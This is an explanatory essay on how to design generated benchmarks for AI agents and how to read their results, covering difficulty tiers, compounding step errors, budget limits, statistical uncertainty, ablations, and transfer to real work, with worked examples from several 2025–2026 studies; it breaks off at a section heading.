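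In a smaller part of their benchmark, Gong and colleagues made four variants of each of 20 phone tasks, changing one condition at a time: instructions in Chinese, reworded instructions, a dark screen theme, or a tablet instead of a phone. The strongest agent, which used Gemini 3 Pro for planning, solved all five versions of only 15% of the tasks. The researchers describe the agents as highly brittle, with near-zero success under variation.

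Taken separately, the changes did little harm to the Gemini agent, which solved 35% of the original tasks and 25–35% of each set of variants. It could have solved at most 25% of the tasks in all five versions, because that share cannot exceed the share it solved in the worst version. But the agent that used GPT-5.1 went from solving eight tasks to three when the instructions were in Chinese. Even if those three were all among the eight it solved in English, a drop of that size could be chance (p = 0.06).

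A controlled change shows that a setting affects an agent's score, but not which ability is responsible. When the supplier list disappears, an agent that can write files may have saved a copy. Its score then depends on whether it takes notes rather than on how much it can remember.

### Difficulty by design and difficulty by measurement

Designers can build a tier by choosing settings that ought to be harder, such as a longer list or a noisier signal. They can also measure difficulty, for example by recording how often a reference solver succeeds or how long people take. The two approaches may give different results, and measured difficulty depends on who is being measured. In Shah and Ozgur's imitation internet, adding one false article barely affected people but eliminated most of GPT-5's correct answers, so it created a much harder tier only for the model.

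*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) bases its difficulty on two settings. Each task is a partly filled timetable or plan with five rows and seven columns. In one version, the agent must choose university courses for the empty slots. Each slot has its own rules, such as a maximum price of 460, and the whole timetable has others, such as a minimum of 85 credits in total. Each empty slot has 25 candidates, only one of which is correct.

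The number of empty slots controls the length of the task. The other setting is the number of decoys, which are candidates that satisfy the rules for their slot but break a rule for the whole timetable. In one example, the agent can rule out 17 of the 25 candidates by looking at a single slot. The other seven wrong candidates are decoys, which it can reject only by considering the rest of the timetable.

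The generator also has to guarantee that no combination of decoys produces a valid timetable. It goes through the slots in order and accepts a decoy only if, with all later slots correct, the timetable breaks a rule whatever the agent chose in the earlier ones. Any wrong timetable that satisfies the slot rules has a last decoy with only correct choices after it, so it must break some other rule.

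Yang and colleagues tested each setting separately. With no decoys, agents took more steps as the number of empty slots increased. With 15 empty slots, scores fell as the number of decoys increased. They then combined six numbers of slots with nine numbers of decoys in six subject areas, which gave 324 tasks. Average scores rose with model size, from 0.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 84.9% for the largest.

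The two settings are linked because the generator divides a fixed total of decoys among the slots. On average, 15 decoys come to three per slot with five slots, but only one per slot with 15. Adding slots therefore makes the task longer but the average choice easier, which could hide part of the effect of length.

### Four tiers in Agentick

Agentick's four tiers raise several settings at once. In a puzzle with keys and doors, for example, the harder tiers have a larger grid, more doors and more need to backtrack. Berseth ran each agent on 25 instances of each of the 37 tasks at each tier, or 3,700 episodes per agent. These are the average success rates for four of them:

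| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the solver's moves | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Reinforcement-learning program | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% |

Every agent did worse at each higher tier, so on average the tiers are in the right order. They are not evenly spaced, though: the four agents' mean success rate falls by 21 points from easy to medium but by only 4 from hard to expert. One reason is that scores on some tasks have little room left to fall. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored zero on five of the reasoning tasks at the hard tier, so the expert tier adds no information about them on those tasks.

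Scores for each tier also show differences that an average would hide. The reinforcement-learning program does not use a language model and was trained separately for each task and tier. It beat GPT-5 mini by 11 points on easy tasks but lost to it on every other tier. A benchmark with only easy tasks would have ranked the two in the opposite order from one with only expert tasks.

### Tuning a tier to a target

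*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeTaL, a method that searches for generator settings that produce a target success rate. A language model called the designer reads a description of the generator and proposes settings. The generator makes a small set of tasks, and the model under test attempts them. The designer then uses the resulting success rate to propose new settings. After ten rounds, the method keeps the settings that came closest to the target.

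The researchers used three generators, for arithmetic, spatial reasoning and airline customer service. They set targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% for OpenAI's o4-mini. With GPT-5 as the designer, the tasks missed the target by an average of 9.0 points for arithmetic, 5.3 for spatial reasoning and 13.2 for airline customer service. A random search that reused promising settings missed by 13.1, 8.4 and 21.3 points. The improvement over this baseline is about 1.5-fold, with large uncertainty, and is smaller than the two- to fourfold gain the researchers report over their baselines in general.

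The settings also came closer to the target during the search than afterwards. On the airline tasks, the best of the ten rounds missed the target by 5.3 points on average, but the same settings missed by 13.2 points on a larger set of new tasks. Some of this gap is expected, because the closest of ten small samples is partly closest by luck. A tuned tier therefore needs a final measurement on new instances.

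A tier tuned in this way is hard for a particular model. Dsouza and colleagues note that tasks that are hard for o4-mini may be only moderately hard for a stronger model. The target success rate also doesn't show why the tasks are hard, since the designer could bring airline success down to 25% by adding passengers, bags, extra changes to the booking, or some of each. Tuning therefore works well for keeping a benchmark hard enough to distinguish agents, but it reveals little about which capabilities they lack.

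### How small errors add up over many steps

When success falls steeply from one tier to the next, it is tempting to conclude that the higher tier requires a skill the agent doesn't have. Often the higher tier is simply longer. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 40 steps |
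|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% |

An agent with a 95% success rate per step solves 60% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of forty-step tasks. Improving the per-step rate to 98% more than triples success on the forty-step tasks, which could easily be mistaken for the sudden arrival of a new ability.

An evaluator can calculate the per-step success rate by taking the *n*th root of the success rate on whole tasks, where *n* is the number of steps. A rate of 13% over 40 steps corresponds to 95% per step, the same as in the shorter tier, so length is enough to explain the drop. If the agent had solved only 2% of the long tasks, the per-step rate would be 91%, and the evaluator would have reason to look for something that made the individual steps harder.

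Yang and colleagues report figures for tau2-bench that allow a rough version of this test. Three models succeeded on 74–79% of the shop tasks but only 34–49% of the telecom tasks. Runs averaged 27 steps in the shop and 60 in telecom. If telecom steps were no harder than shop steps, the extra length would lower success to 51–59%. Length could therefore explain more than half of the gap, but not all of it.

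The same reasoning applies to Agentick, where GPT-5 mini's drop from 49.4% to 18.9% is about what one would expect if expert tasks took 2.4 times as many steps as easy ones and nothing else changed. To explain the reinforcement-learning program's drop in the same way, expert tasks would have to take 4.5 times as many steps. These figures average over 37 very different tasks, so they show only that length might explain much of the drop.

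The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. But agents do recover. An agent with 95% success per step that fixed half of its mistakes would solve 36% of the forty-step tasks instead of 13%. Mistakes are often not independent either. The coding agents in Mehta's study tended to misread the same bug reports on every run. Because a misreading at the start spoils short and long tasks alike, success would then fall less with length than the formula predicts. Varying only the length, as Yang and colleagues did when they removed the decoys, and logging where each run first went wrong is safer.

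### Limits that bind only on hard tasks

Harder tiers also bring agents closer to limits unrelated to skill. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, lists six factors that evaluations commonly fail to separate, including the task, the harness, and the model with its settings, such as maximum output length. In Lorup's results on DeepSeek, a larger token budget and more reasoning effort closed more than half of the gap to the reference solver.

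Yang and colleagues limited each response to 16,384 tokens, as Lorup did at first, and counted a run as failed if the model exceeded the limit more than three times. A rule like this penalizes long tasks more than short ones. If 2% of responses were too long, 14% of runs with 100 responses would fail for that reason alone, compared with 85% of runs with 300. On a chart, these failures would look like an inability to plan far ahead.

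The researchers stopped every run after 600 steps. Qwen3.5-9B used 134 steps on average. MiniMax-M2.1 averaged 454, even with single-slot tasks included, so many of its runs on the larger timetables probably reached the limit. Its score of 57.1% may understate what it could do with a higher limit, though a user paying for the extra steps might consider its slowness a weakness.

Designers sometimes tighten a limit on purpose. In one of Agentick's puzzles, the agent has to press switches and then retrace its path. The harder tiers have more switches, larger rooms, and fewer spare steps. An agent that fails these tiers may have lost track of the switches, or may have found them all and run out of steps. To tell these apart, an evaluator could rerun the expert instances with a generous step limit, or keep the limit and use only as many switches as the easy tier has.

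### Reading a profile

Once designers have dealt with these problems, a profile across dimensions and tiers can be much more informative than an average. On the 644 harder tasks in *OmniaBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 368 and the open model GLM-5.2 solved 366. Shen and colleagues built each task by one of four methods, so a breakdown by method avoids the double counting that affects the capability labels.

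| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a simulated user | 354 | 55% | 55% |
| Single request that needs a chain of tools | 200 | 59% | 69% |
| Scheduling, allocation and similar problems | 60 | 65% | 27% |
| Procedures with branches and loops | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| All | 644 | 57% | 57% |

A company that wants an agent to draw up staff rosters should prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the totals are almost equal. The totals also depend on how many tasks of each type the benchmark contains. If all four types counted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol would lead by almost five points instead of 0.3.

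The table's 38-point gap on scheduling is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval is roughly 22 to 55 points. The 10-point gap on procedures could be due to chance, because it is based on 30 tasks and its interval runs from 35 points in GLM's favour to 15 in GPT's.

A profile needs many more instances than an average because each cell has to support its own estimate. In Yang and colleagues' grid, each combination of slots and decoys has six tasks, one from each subject area. If an agent solves three of the six, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 12% to 88%. Even an agent that solves all six might have a true rate of only 54%. The pattern across the grid is still informative, but a single dark square on the chart is not. Even with 25 instances, the number Berseth used for each task and tier, an agent that solves ten could have a true rate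 anywhere from 21% to 61%.

| Instances in the cell | Solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 12–88% |
| 25 | 10 | 21–61% |
| 100 | 50 | 40–60% |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40%, an evaluator needs just under 100 instances in each cell. Covering all 54 combinations in the timetable grid would then require more than 5,000 runs per agent instead of 324.

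A factorial design needs fewer tasks because every run provides evidence about both settings. Yang and colleagues have six tasks per combination, but 54 for each number of empty slots and 36 for each number of decoys. If an agent solves half of the 54, the confidence interval for its success rate is about 36% to 64%. That is narrow enough to detect a large effect of the number of empty slots, but six tasks per combination are too few to show whether decoys make that effect larger.

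Evaluators should also expect a few false alarms. In a profile with ten dimensions and four tiers, about two of the 40 intervals will miss the true value by chance. Because the tasks are generated, the evaluator can easily check a suspicious cell by drawing a hundred new instances with the same settings and seeing whether the weakness is still there.

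## From a pattern of failures to a missing capability

Suppose an agent passes all its invoice tasks except those that show the list of approved suppliers only once, at the start. The scores alone don't establish that the agent lacks memory, because that conclusion also depends on how the tasks differ and what was available to the agent.

### The inference and its premises

Written out in full, with D standing for a capability such as memory, the argument is:

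1. The tasks that the agent fails differ from the ones it solves only in requiring D.
2. The agent still fails when a task requires as little of D as possible.
3. Its instructions, perception, tools and budget were sufficient.
4. Therefore, the agent lacks D.

Changing one generator setting supports premise 1 much better than labelling finished tasks does, but even one setting can change several demands on the agent. An agent that sees the supplier list only once has to remember it and also realize at the start that it will need the list later. Failing at either produces the same wrong total.

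Premise 2 separates a missing ability from a limited one. An agent that handles five suppliers but not 200 has some memory. A score of zero at the easiest tier is stronger evidence that the ability is missing, but an agent that fails all of ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, that limit falls to 3%. A benchmark's easiest tier may also be much harder than the easiest possible task.

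Premise 3 is the hardest to defend because there is no complete list of things that might have been insufficient. An evaluator can relax a suspected limit and see whether the score changes, as Lorup did with the token limit. If the score doesn't change, that limit probably wasn't the cause, but another one might be.

Even when all three premises hold, the agent may have the ability and not use it. The three possible diagnoses for the invoice agent call for different repairs:

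| Diagnosis | What the logs might show | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no means | The list has left the agent's context, and the agent has nowhere to save it | A notes file |
| The agent has the ability but doesn't use it | The agent has a notes file but never writes to it | An instruction to save the list |
| The agent lacks the ability | The agent saves the list when told to, but records the wrong names | A different or retrained model |

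Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, similarly distinguish between a component, such as a memory store, and how well an agent uses it. An agent may have an adequate store and still fail to reconcile new information with what the store already holds. They propose testing memory by keeping a task fixed while changing the distance between learning a fact and needing it, or by inserting facts that contradict later ones. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

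### Switches and gates in MultiNet v2.0

The maze study *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* makes this kind of inference in detail. Its environment, an early version of the MultiNet v2.0 benchmark, has four families of mechanisms, each intended to isolate one requirement. Keys and doors test whether an agent can operate something familiar, and switches and gates test whether it can discover how something unfamiliar works. Chains of mechanisms test whether it can act in the right order, and decoys such as useless keys test whether it can recover from a wasted trip.

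The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or toggle something, or declare that it is done. To take a key, it must stand on the key and pick it up. To open a door, it must stand next to the door with the matching key and toggle. To open a gate, it must stand on the gate's switch and toggle. Nobody tells the agent these rules. It sees pictures of the current maze and the three previous steps, along with its inventory, its recent actions and a summary of what the mechanisms have done so far.

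The reference solver is a breadth-first search. It tries every action from the starting state, then every action from each resulting state, and so on until it reaches the goal. A state includes the agent's position, direction and inventory as well as which doors and gates are open, so the first solution the search finds is also the shortest. If *d* is the number of actions that the solver still needs, the agent's progress is

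*p* = 1 − *d*(final state) / *d*(starting state).

For example, if a maze takes 40 actions and the agent stops when 30 remain, its progress is 0.25. Picking up the right key or opening a door counts as progress. Standing beside the goal but separated from it by a locked door counts for little, because the agent still has to go back and find the key.

The researchers built 214 mazes by hand and with a language model. They checked that each maze was solvable, flagged mechanisms that an agent could ignore, and made sure that no single decoy could make a maze impossible. They then tested five models on 50 of the mazes, 35 of which contained a switch and a gate.

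| Model | Solved without a switch (of 15) | Solved with a switch (of 35) | Mean progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0.45 |

The first three models solved 6 of 150 episodes, and the two newer ones solved 18 of 100. Astra solved 11 of 15 mazes without a switch and none of the 35 with one. This difference is too large to be due to chance, although Astra's true success rate on mazes with a switch could still be as high as 8%.

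Of the 132 times the first three models used the toggle action, 15 opened a door, two flipped a switch and the rest had no effect. Doors and switches each require one toggle from the right place, so the researchers argue that an agent that can see, reach and open a door lacks only the knowledge of what a switch does. A key has the same colour as its door, which suggests the connection, but a switch is a circle on the floor with no visible link to its gate. The agent therefore has to discover the switch's purpose by experiment, and the researchers conclude that the models failed to do so.

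### Testing the maze conclusion against its own data

MultiNet lets an experimenter add a switch to a maze without changing anything else, which would satisfy premise 1. But the main results compare different mazes, adjusting statistically for the length of the shortest solution. After this adjustment, a switch and gate lowered progress by 0.57 for Astra and 0.38 for Opus 5.5, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the older models. The researchers note that the gap widens as models improve. However, the older models' progress averaged less than 0.2, so it could not fall by much.

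The two newer models also made a mistake that casts doubt on the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar mechanisms. In standard MiniGrid, an agent picks up a key from the next square. Opus 5.5 tried this 570 times in MultiNet, where it doesn't work, and tried to pick up a key only seven times while standing on it. All eight of its failures on mazes without a switch ended in repeated attempts from the next square. Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times and toggled uselessly 66 times, aiming at gates as though they were doors. It never toggled while standing on a switch. The models' difficulty may therefore be in giving up an assumption that keeps failing, even when the object is familiar.

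Premise 2 is also uncertain. The shortest solutions in the wider pool take nine actions, but every maze in the test takes at least 20. In 67 of the 105 episodes that had a working switch, the older models never stood on one, so those episodes provide little evidence about what they would have done on a switch.

The apparent cause of difficulty depends on which mazes the analyst includes. Across all 150 episodes by the older models, path length explained 17% of the variation in progress and the number of gates explained 12%. In the 69 episodes with solutions of 45 actions or fewer, path length explained 1% and the number of gates explained 26%. The researchers attribute path length's larger share in the full set to the wide range of path lengths, since the models made almost no progress in very long mazes, whatever mechanisms those mazes contained. An evaluator who had only the long mazes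 might have blamed poor planning for the failures.

To choose the conditions for the main experiment, the researchers had tested the older models on 15 other mazes. Each row of this table changes one thing from the baseline, in which the models received a picture and a text description of the maze:

| Condition | Episodes solved (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 27 |
| Explanation of each mechanism added | 25 |
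| Worked example removed | 25 |
| Chat history kept for three turns | 15 |
| Text description removed | 5 |
| Extended thinking added | 30 |

The main experiment used pictures without text, the weakest of these conditions, to test whether a model could work out the effect of an action by comparing two pictures. Poor perception is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the failures. A model that can open a door with a key must see a good deal, but it may still miss a gate opening on the other side of the maze.

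Explaining the mechanisms did not raise the number of solved episodes, which suggests that ignorance of the rules was not the main obstacle. However, the models in that trial also had the text description and a worked example, so they may already have known enough. The researchers did not test the explanation with pictures alone, where it would matter most.

They also do not report how many of the 27 baseline solutions involved a switch. If 70% of those 15 mazes had switches, as in the main test, at most 14 of the 45 episodes had no switch. The older models would then have solved at least 13 episodes with switches, and it would be wrong to claim that they could not discover how a switch works. If most of the 15 mazes had no switches, the trial provides little evidence either way.

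The harness may have contributed too. It sent each request without the earlier conversation, and 472 of the 2,599 prompts that Opus 5.5 received were identical to the previous one. A model is likely to repeat itself when it gets the same prompt again. A longer record of failed attempts might help, though keeping three turns of chat history made the results worse in the preliminary trial.

The budget is also in question. A watchdog ended 139 of the first 150 episodes, and every failed episode of the newer models, because the agent had stalled. The researchers define a stall as 30 steps with no change in position, inventory or mechanisms. But Astra typically visited seven different squares in its last 30 steps, so the rule they applied must have been broader. It may have stopped some agents that were still exploring.

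The breadth-first search has access to all the rules, so it shows that a maze has a solution, but not that an agent could discover the rules from the pictures. Lorup's reference solvers, which received only the information available to the agent, were better evidence that an agent could do this. A human baseline would also have helped, but the researchers did not run one.

### Removing one component at a time

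The maze experiment varies the task and keeps the architecture fixed. In an ablation, the experimenter instead removes or adds one component, keeps the model, tasks and other components the same, and compares the results. The CAD study did this when it relaxed the rule that an agent must measure its part before claiming success.

Architecture deserves this attention because failures often start outside the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practical experience with coding agents, reports this as a consistent pattern. It also reports that improving one part of a system often fails to improve the final result.

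If success falls when the experimenter removes a component, the architecture was relying on it. If success stays the same, the component may be useless, or the agent may have been failing for another reason. If success rises after the experimenter adds a component, that suggests the agent previously lacked the capability it provides. Both experiments should include tasks that don't need that capability, because the component may have other functions. A memory module might also track which steps the agent has finished, so removing it would hurt almost any long task.

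### Memory in phone agents

*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate Android phones. Most of its 128 tasks require an agent to carry information from one screen or app to another. In one, the agent has to find an apartment, look up a company's address, calculate the commute, and write the results in a notes app. The ablations used 40 of the tasks.

M3A, an agent that uses a separate memory module to store what it has seen, solved 13 of the 40 tasks (32.5%). Without the module, it solved one (2.5%). The researchers conclude that such agents need short-term memory.

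They also report each agent's success on memory tasks divided by its success on ordinary tasks. These ratios imply that the 40 tasks consisted of 35 memory tasks and five ordinary ones, with the following results:

| Agent | Memory tasks solved (of 35) | Ordinary tasks solved (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| M3A | 9 | 4 |
| M3A without its memory module | 0 | 1 |
| M3A with the full conversation | 16 | 5 |
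| GUI-Owl-7B | 0 | 3 |
| GUI-Owl-7B without its memory component | 0 | 3 |

M3A clearly depended on its module. Without it, M3A also did worse on the ordinary tasks, which suggests that the module did more than store facts for later, although five tasks are too few to be sure. The results for GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to operate phones, don't support the general conclusion. It solved no memory tasks on its first attempt even with its component, so removing the component could not have lowered that score.

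Giving M3A the full conversation history raised its success rate to 52.5%, and its success rate across all 128 tasks rose by a similar amount. Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model was evidently capable of solving the tasks that only the version with the full history solved. The original M3A failed those tasks because it lacked that history.

A language model judged all these runs, and about one in six of the successes it reports on this benchmark is wrong. That error rate could explain a difference of one or two tasks, but not a drop from 13 to one.

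The budget can also make a capable architecture look incapable. Agent-S2, which has short-term and long-term memory, used about 42,000 tokens per step. It solved 27.3% of the tasks under a limit on steps but none under a limit on total tokens. An evaluator who saw only the second result could easily have concluded that its memory didn't work.

### The same model in different frameworks

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software package that supplies ready-made memory, planning and coordination. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, first released in February 2026) compared nine frameworks. Each experiment varied one aspect of the design and kept the model the same.

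One experiment was about planning. A model answered questions directly, wrote a plan in the fixed format that the CrewAI framework requires, or wrote a plan in its own words. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | No plan | Fixed format | Own words | Format errors with fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, school arithmetic | 13% | 3% | 29% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, harder mathematics | 80% | 48% | 76% | 49% |
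| GPT-4.1, harder mathematics | 86% | 60% | 84% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, harder mathematics | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

Qwen-7B's score of 3% more than doubled when it could plan in its own words, so much of its failure came from the format. Orogat and colleagues attribute the losses among weaker models to format errors, not poor reasoning. But GPT-4.1 lost 26 points on the harder problems without making any format errors. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for its loss. The researchers ran most configurations once, but when they repeated this experiment with four other models, scores varied by at most 4.1 points.

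In another experiment, on memory, the researchers took a LangGraph agent that could search a store of earlier text and added a short window of recent context. This raised the score for finding facts from 33.2 to 44.9, but lowered the score for understanding long texts from 30.4 to 17.6 and the score for handling facts that had changed from 20.2 to zero. An evaluator who tested only fact-finding would have missed both declines and judged the window an improvement.

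Sometimes a missing component can be identified from the design itself. None of the frameworks had a built-in way to revise or delete a stored fact. But the LangGraph agent without the window still answered 36% of simple questions about changed facts correctly, so an architecture that lacks a component can still provide part of its function.

The comparison also tested whether GPT-4o-mini had adequate instructions for writing programs that make predictions from data. Telling the model that it was a data scientist made almost no difference. On Yelp reviews, a tool that described the data did not help either, but detailed instructions from experts raised the score (F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy) from 42 to 96 out of 100. On a smaller data set about Wi-Fi, the instructions and the tool both helped. The Yelp result suggests the model could write the program but didn't know, or didn't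 apply, the right method. However, 96 is suspiciously high for predicting star ratings, and the program may have used a column that gave the rating away.

### When an added module lowers the score

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for memory than *MemGUI-Bench*, which might suggest that more memory is always better. Liu, Yu and colleagues used DDR-Bench, in which an agent explores a database without a question to answer and reports what it finds. A language model then checks whether the findings support a list of known facts. The team scored both the agent's notes at each step and its final report.

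They added two modules, one at a time, to an agent based on Qwen3-Next-80B. One made the model reason longer before each action. The other gave it a note for summarizing its work.

| Database and output | Original agent | Longer reasoning | Summary note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts, step notes | 45.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Company accounts, final report | 31.1% | 37.3% | 25.2% |
| Wearable sensors, step notes | 35.4% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
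| Wearable sensors, final report | 32.9% | 33.1% | 35.9% |
| Hospital records, step notes | 16.8% | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Hospital records, final report | 20.8% | 20.7% | 14.3% |

Seven of the 12 scores fell, two of them by only 0.1 points. The modules also changed how long the agent worked. On the company accounts, it took 28 turns on average with neither module, 18 with the note and 12 with longer reasoning. This is a general problem for ablations of agents. Changing one component also changes the agent's actions and may make it stop earlier, so the experiment measures the combined effect of these changes.

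The note also replaced part of the agent's history. The original agent could see all of its history, whereas the agent with the note saw only the summary and its most recent turns. In the phone experiment, M3A did worst without its memory module, better with it, and best with the full conversation. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A summary is much better than nothing but can be worse than the complete record, at least while the record fits in the model's context.

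DDR-Bench also provides evidence that an agent can have abilities it doesn't use. When the researchers turned the known facts into explicit questions, the agent got 70.6% of the facts about companies, compared with 45.6% in its step notes without questions. It evidently could do many analyses that it didn't do unprompted. But a question can hint at its answer, so some of the gain may come from the task being easier. On the wearable-sensor data, the questions did not help.

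Liu and colleagues examined 206 errors by various models on the benchmark and attributed 58% to insufficient exploration. Changing how the agent chooses what to investigate would address those errors better than giving it another analysis tool.

### Testing an explanation on new tasks

Reading a log often suggests a cause for a failure. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, built a system that tests such explanations by generating new tasks. It works in three stages:

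1. A language model builds a variation of an existing benchmark task, together with a checker and a reference solution. The reference solution must pass, doing nothing must fail, and a separate reviewer looks for defects. If the agent then fails the task, a model reads the log and proposes a cause.
2. The system builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected cause but change things such as the subject, data or output format. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved its report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. The same agent attempts the siblings.
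3. The system groups failures that seem to have the same cause and writes a description of each group.

An explanation counts as a behaviour of the agent if the error recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with at least three siblings tested. It counts as specific to the original task if the error never recurs.

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of models and harnesses and collected 1,244 failures. They used sibling tasks to test 119 of the proposed explanations, and 94 had enough siblings for a verdict. For 48 of the 94, the error never recurred. For another 26, it recurred in some siblings, and only 20 met the standard for a behaviour of the agent.

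In a separate check, two people judged whether the system's descriptions matched 30 failures and accepted 90% of them. The samples differed, but the contrast suggests that a description can fit a failure well without identifying a cause that matters elsewhere.

The sibling test makes errors in both directions. An agent usually attempts each sibling three times. If a bad habit appears in 10% of attempts, nine attempts across three siblings will miss it 39% of the time, and the system would then attribute the failure to the original task. A language model also judges whether the same error has recurred, so it may miss a repetition or report a false one.

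Many of the resulting descriptions concern agents that seem to have an ability but don't use it. Some agents planned a tool call and never made it. Others kept researching until the run ended and never created the file they were supposed to deliver. Saying that these agents cannot write files would be misleading. A harness that reserved time for delivery, or kept the run open until a file existed, might prevent many of these failures.

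The same model can also fail differently in another harness. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs of configurations that differed only in harness or model version. Four of them shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs. Some errors therefore persist when one part changes, but nine pairs are too few to estimate how often. Raw failure counts are even less informative. The search found 105 failures for Claude Sonnet 5 in one harness and none in another, but it did not use the same tasks or equal effort for every configuration.

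### When "lacks" is the right word

An evaluator who wants to say that an agent lacks a capability should be able to produce most of the following evidence:

- Matched tasks: the agent solves an instance, then fails when the generator changes only the demand for the capability.
- The simplest case: it fails the easiest task that still needs the capability, in enough runs to rule out a modest success rate.
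- Sufficient means: a solver or a person succeeds with the same information. The agent still fails with clearer input, a larger budget and the necessary tools.
- Attempted use: the logs show that the agent tried to use the capability after receiving an explicit instruction, and that the attempt failed.
- Recurrence: the same failure appears in tasks with different subjects and formats.

Evidence of this kind from one harness shows what that architecture lacks. To conclude that the model itself lacks a capability, the evaluator would have to repeat the tests in several harnesses that supply the means needed for the tasks in different ways.

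By this standard, the maze results show only that none of the five models solved a maze containing a switch when given pictures in this harness. The preliminary trial does not settle whether the three older models can solve one from a text description.

A useful next experiment would be to keep the pictures but tell Astra to stand on the switch and toggle. If it then solved the mazes, it can see and operate the switch, and its difficulty would be discovering the rule. If it still failed, at least part of the problem would lie elsewhere. The researchers plan to add other unfamiliar mechanisms and to rebuild the mazes in text, which would show whether the failure extends beyond this one pictured switch.

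## Whether results on generated tasks carry over to real work

An evaluator may be able to show that an agent forgets a list of suppliers in generated invoice tasks, but a company that wants the agent for its accounts department needs to know how often it will get real invoices wrong.

### What the score is supposed to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people say it measures. It depends on the claim as well as the test. Suppose an agent finds every duplicate in 95 of 100 generated invoice folders, all from new seeds. Someone might use this result to support any of these claims:

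- The agent will succeed on most other folders from the same generator. This follows directly, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 89% to 98%.
- The agent can find duplicate invoices. This also requires the generated duplicates to resemble real ones. The generator makes exact copies, but a real supplier may send the same bill twice with different numbers and dates.
- The agent can do an accounts clerk's job. A clerk also has to decide when to call the supplier, and may notice problems that nobody asked about.

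Generating another 10,000 folders would narrow the confidence interval for the first claim but add almost no evidence for the other two. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which has 24 families of tasks about fictional people and companies, makes only the first kind of claim. It describes its results as performance on these tasks "rather than a proven transfer to unseen problems".

### Tasks that developers can train for

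Kapoor and colleagues raise the most serious objection to relying on such scores: "whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for". A benchmark needs exact instructions and an automatic check, and so does reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing the check. Developers can therefore train a model on tasks much like those in the benchmark, and its score may rise faster than its ability to do other work. Some benchmarking platforms, such as Harbor, are also training platforms.

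Even a benchmark built from real work can stop being a good measure of ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described that collection of bug reports as increasingly contaminated and recommended a successor. Generated tasks carry a similar risk. Practice on a task generator raised the score of Lorup's small model on new instances but not on a related task.

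How much this matters depends on how well the training generalizes, and some results are better than Lorup's. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone. This substantially raised the model's scores on other agent benchmarks, whereas training only on code and search tasks did not. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a model that operates a web browser. Its developers built imitations of four real websites, including GitHub and Allrecipes, and found that training on them improved the model's performance on the live sites. This kind of transfer is fairly easy because the imitations copied the same sites that the test used.

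Training on generated tasks can teach skills that are useful elsewhere. But it may raise scores on those tasks much more than it improves the agent's real work, so a high score after such training needs to be confirmed on a different kind of task.

### The missing mess

The other half of the objection is that benchmarks leave out the complications of real work, such as vague requests and unexpected events. Designers can add some of these. *WebForge* (2026), which generates websites for testing agents, uses images and product information from real sites and adds pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays. Its designers expect this to narrow the gap between generated and real websites, but we can't determine the size of the gap from a list of realistic features.

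Some messy conditions are also hard to combine with a known answer. If a request for "the supplier total" doesn't mention tax, the checker may mark a reasonable answer wrong, as happened with the ambiguous bracket in the CAD study. The designer can remove the ambiguity by specifying the tax treatment, or can make asking for clarification the right response. Requiring clarification works only for ambiguities the designer planned. Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks can simulate some messy conditions but not fully reproduce them.

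### Scores that are too low

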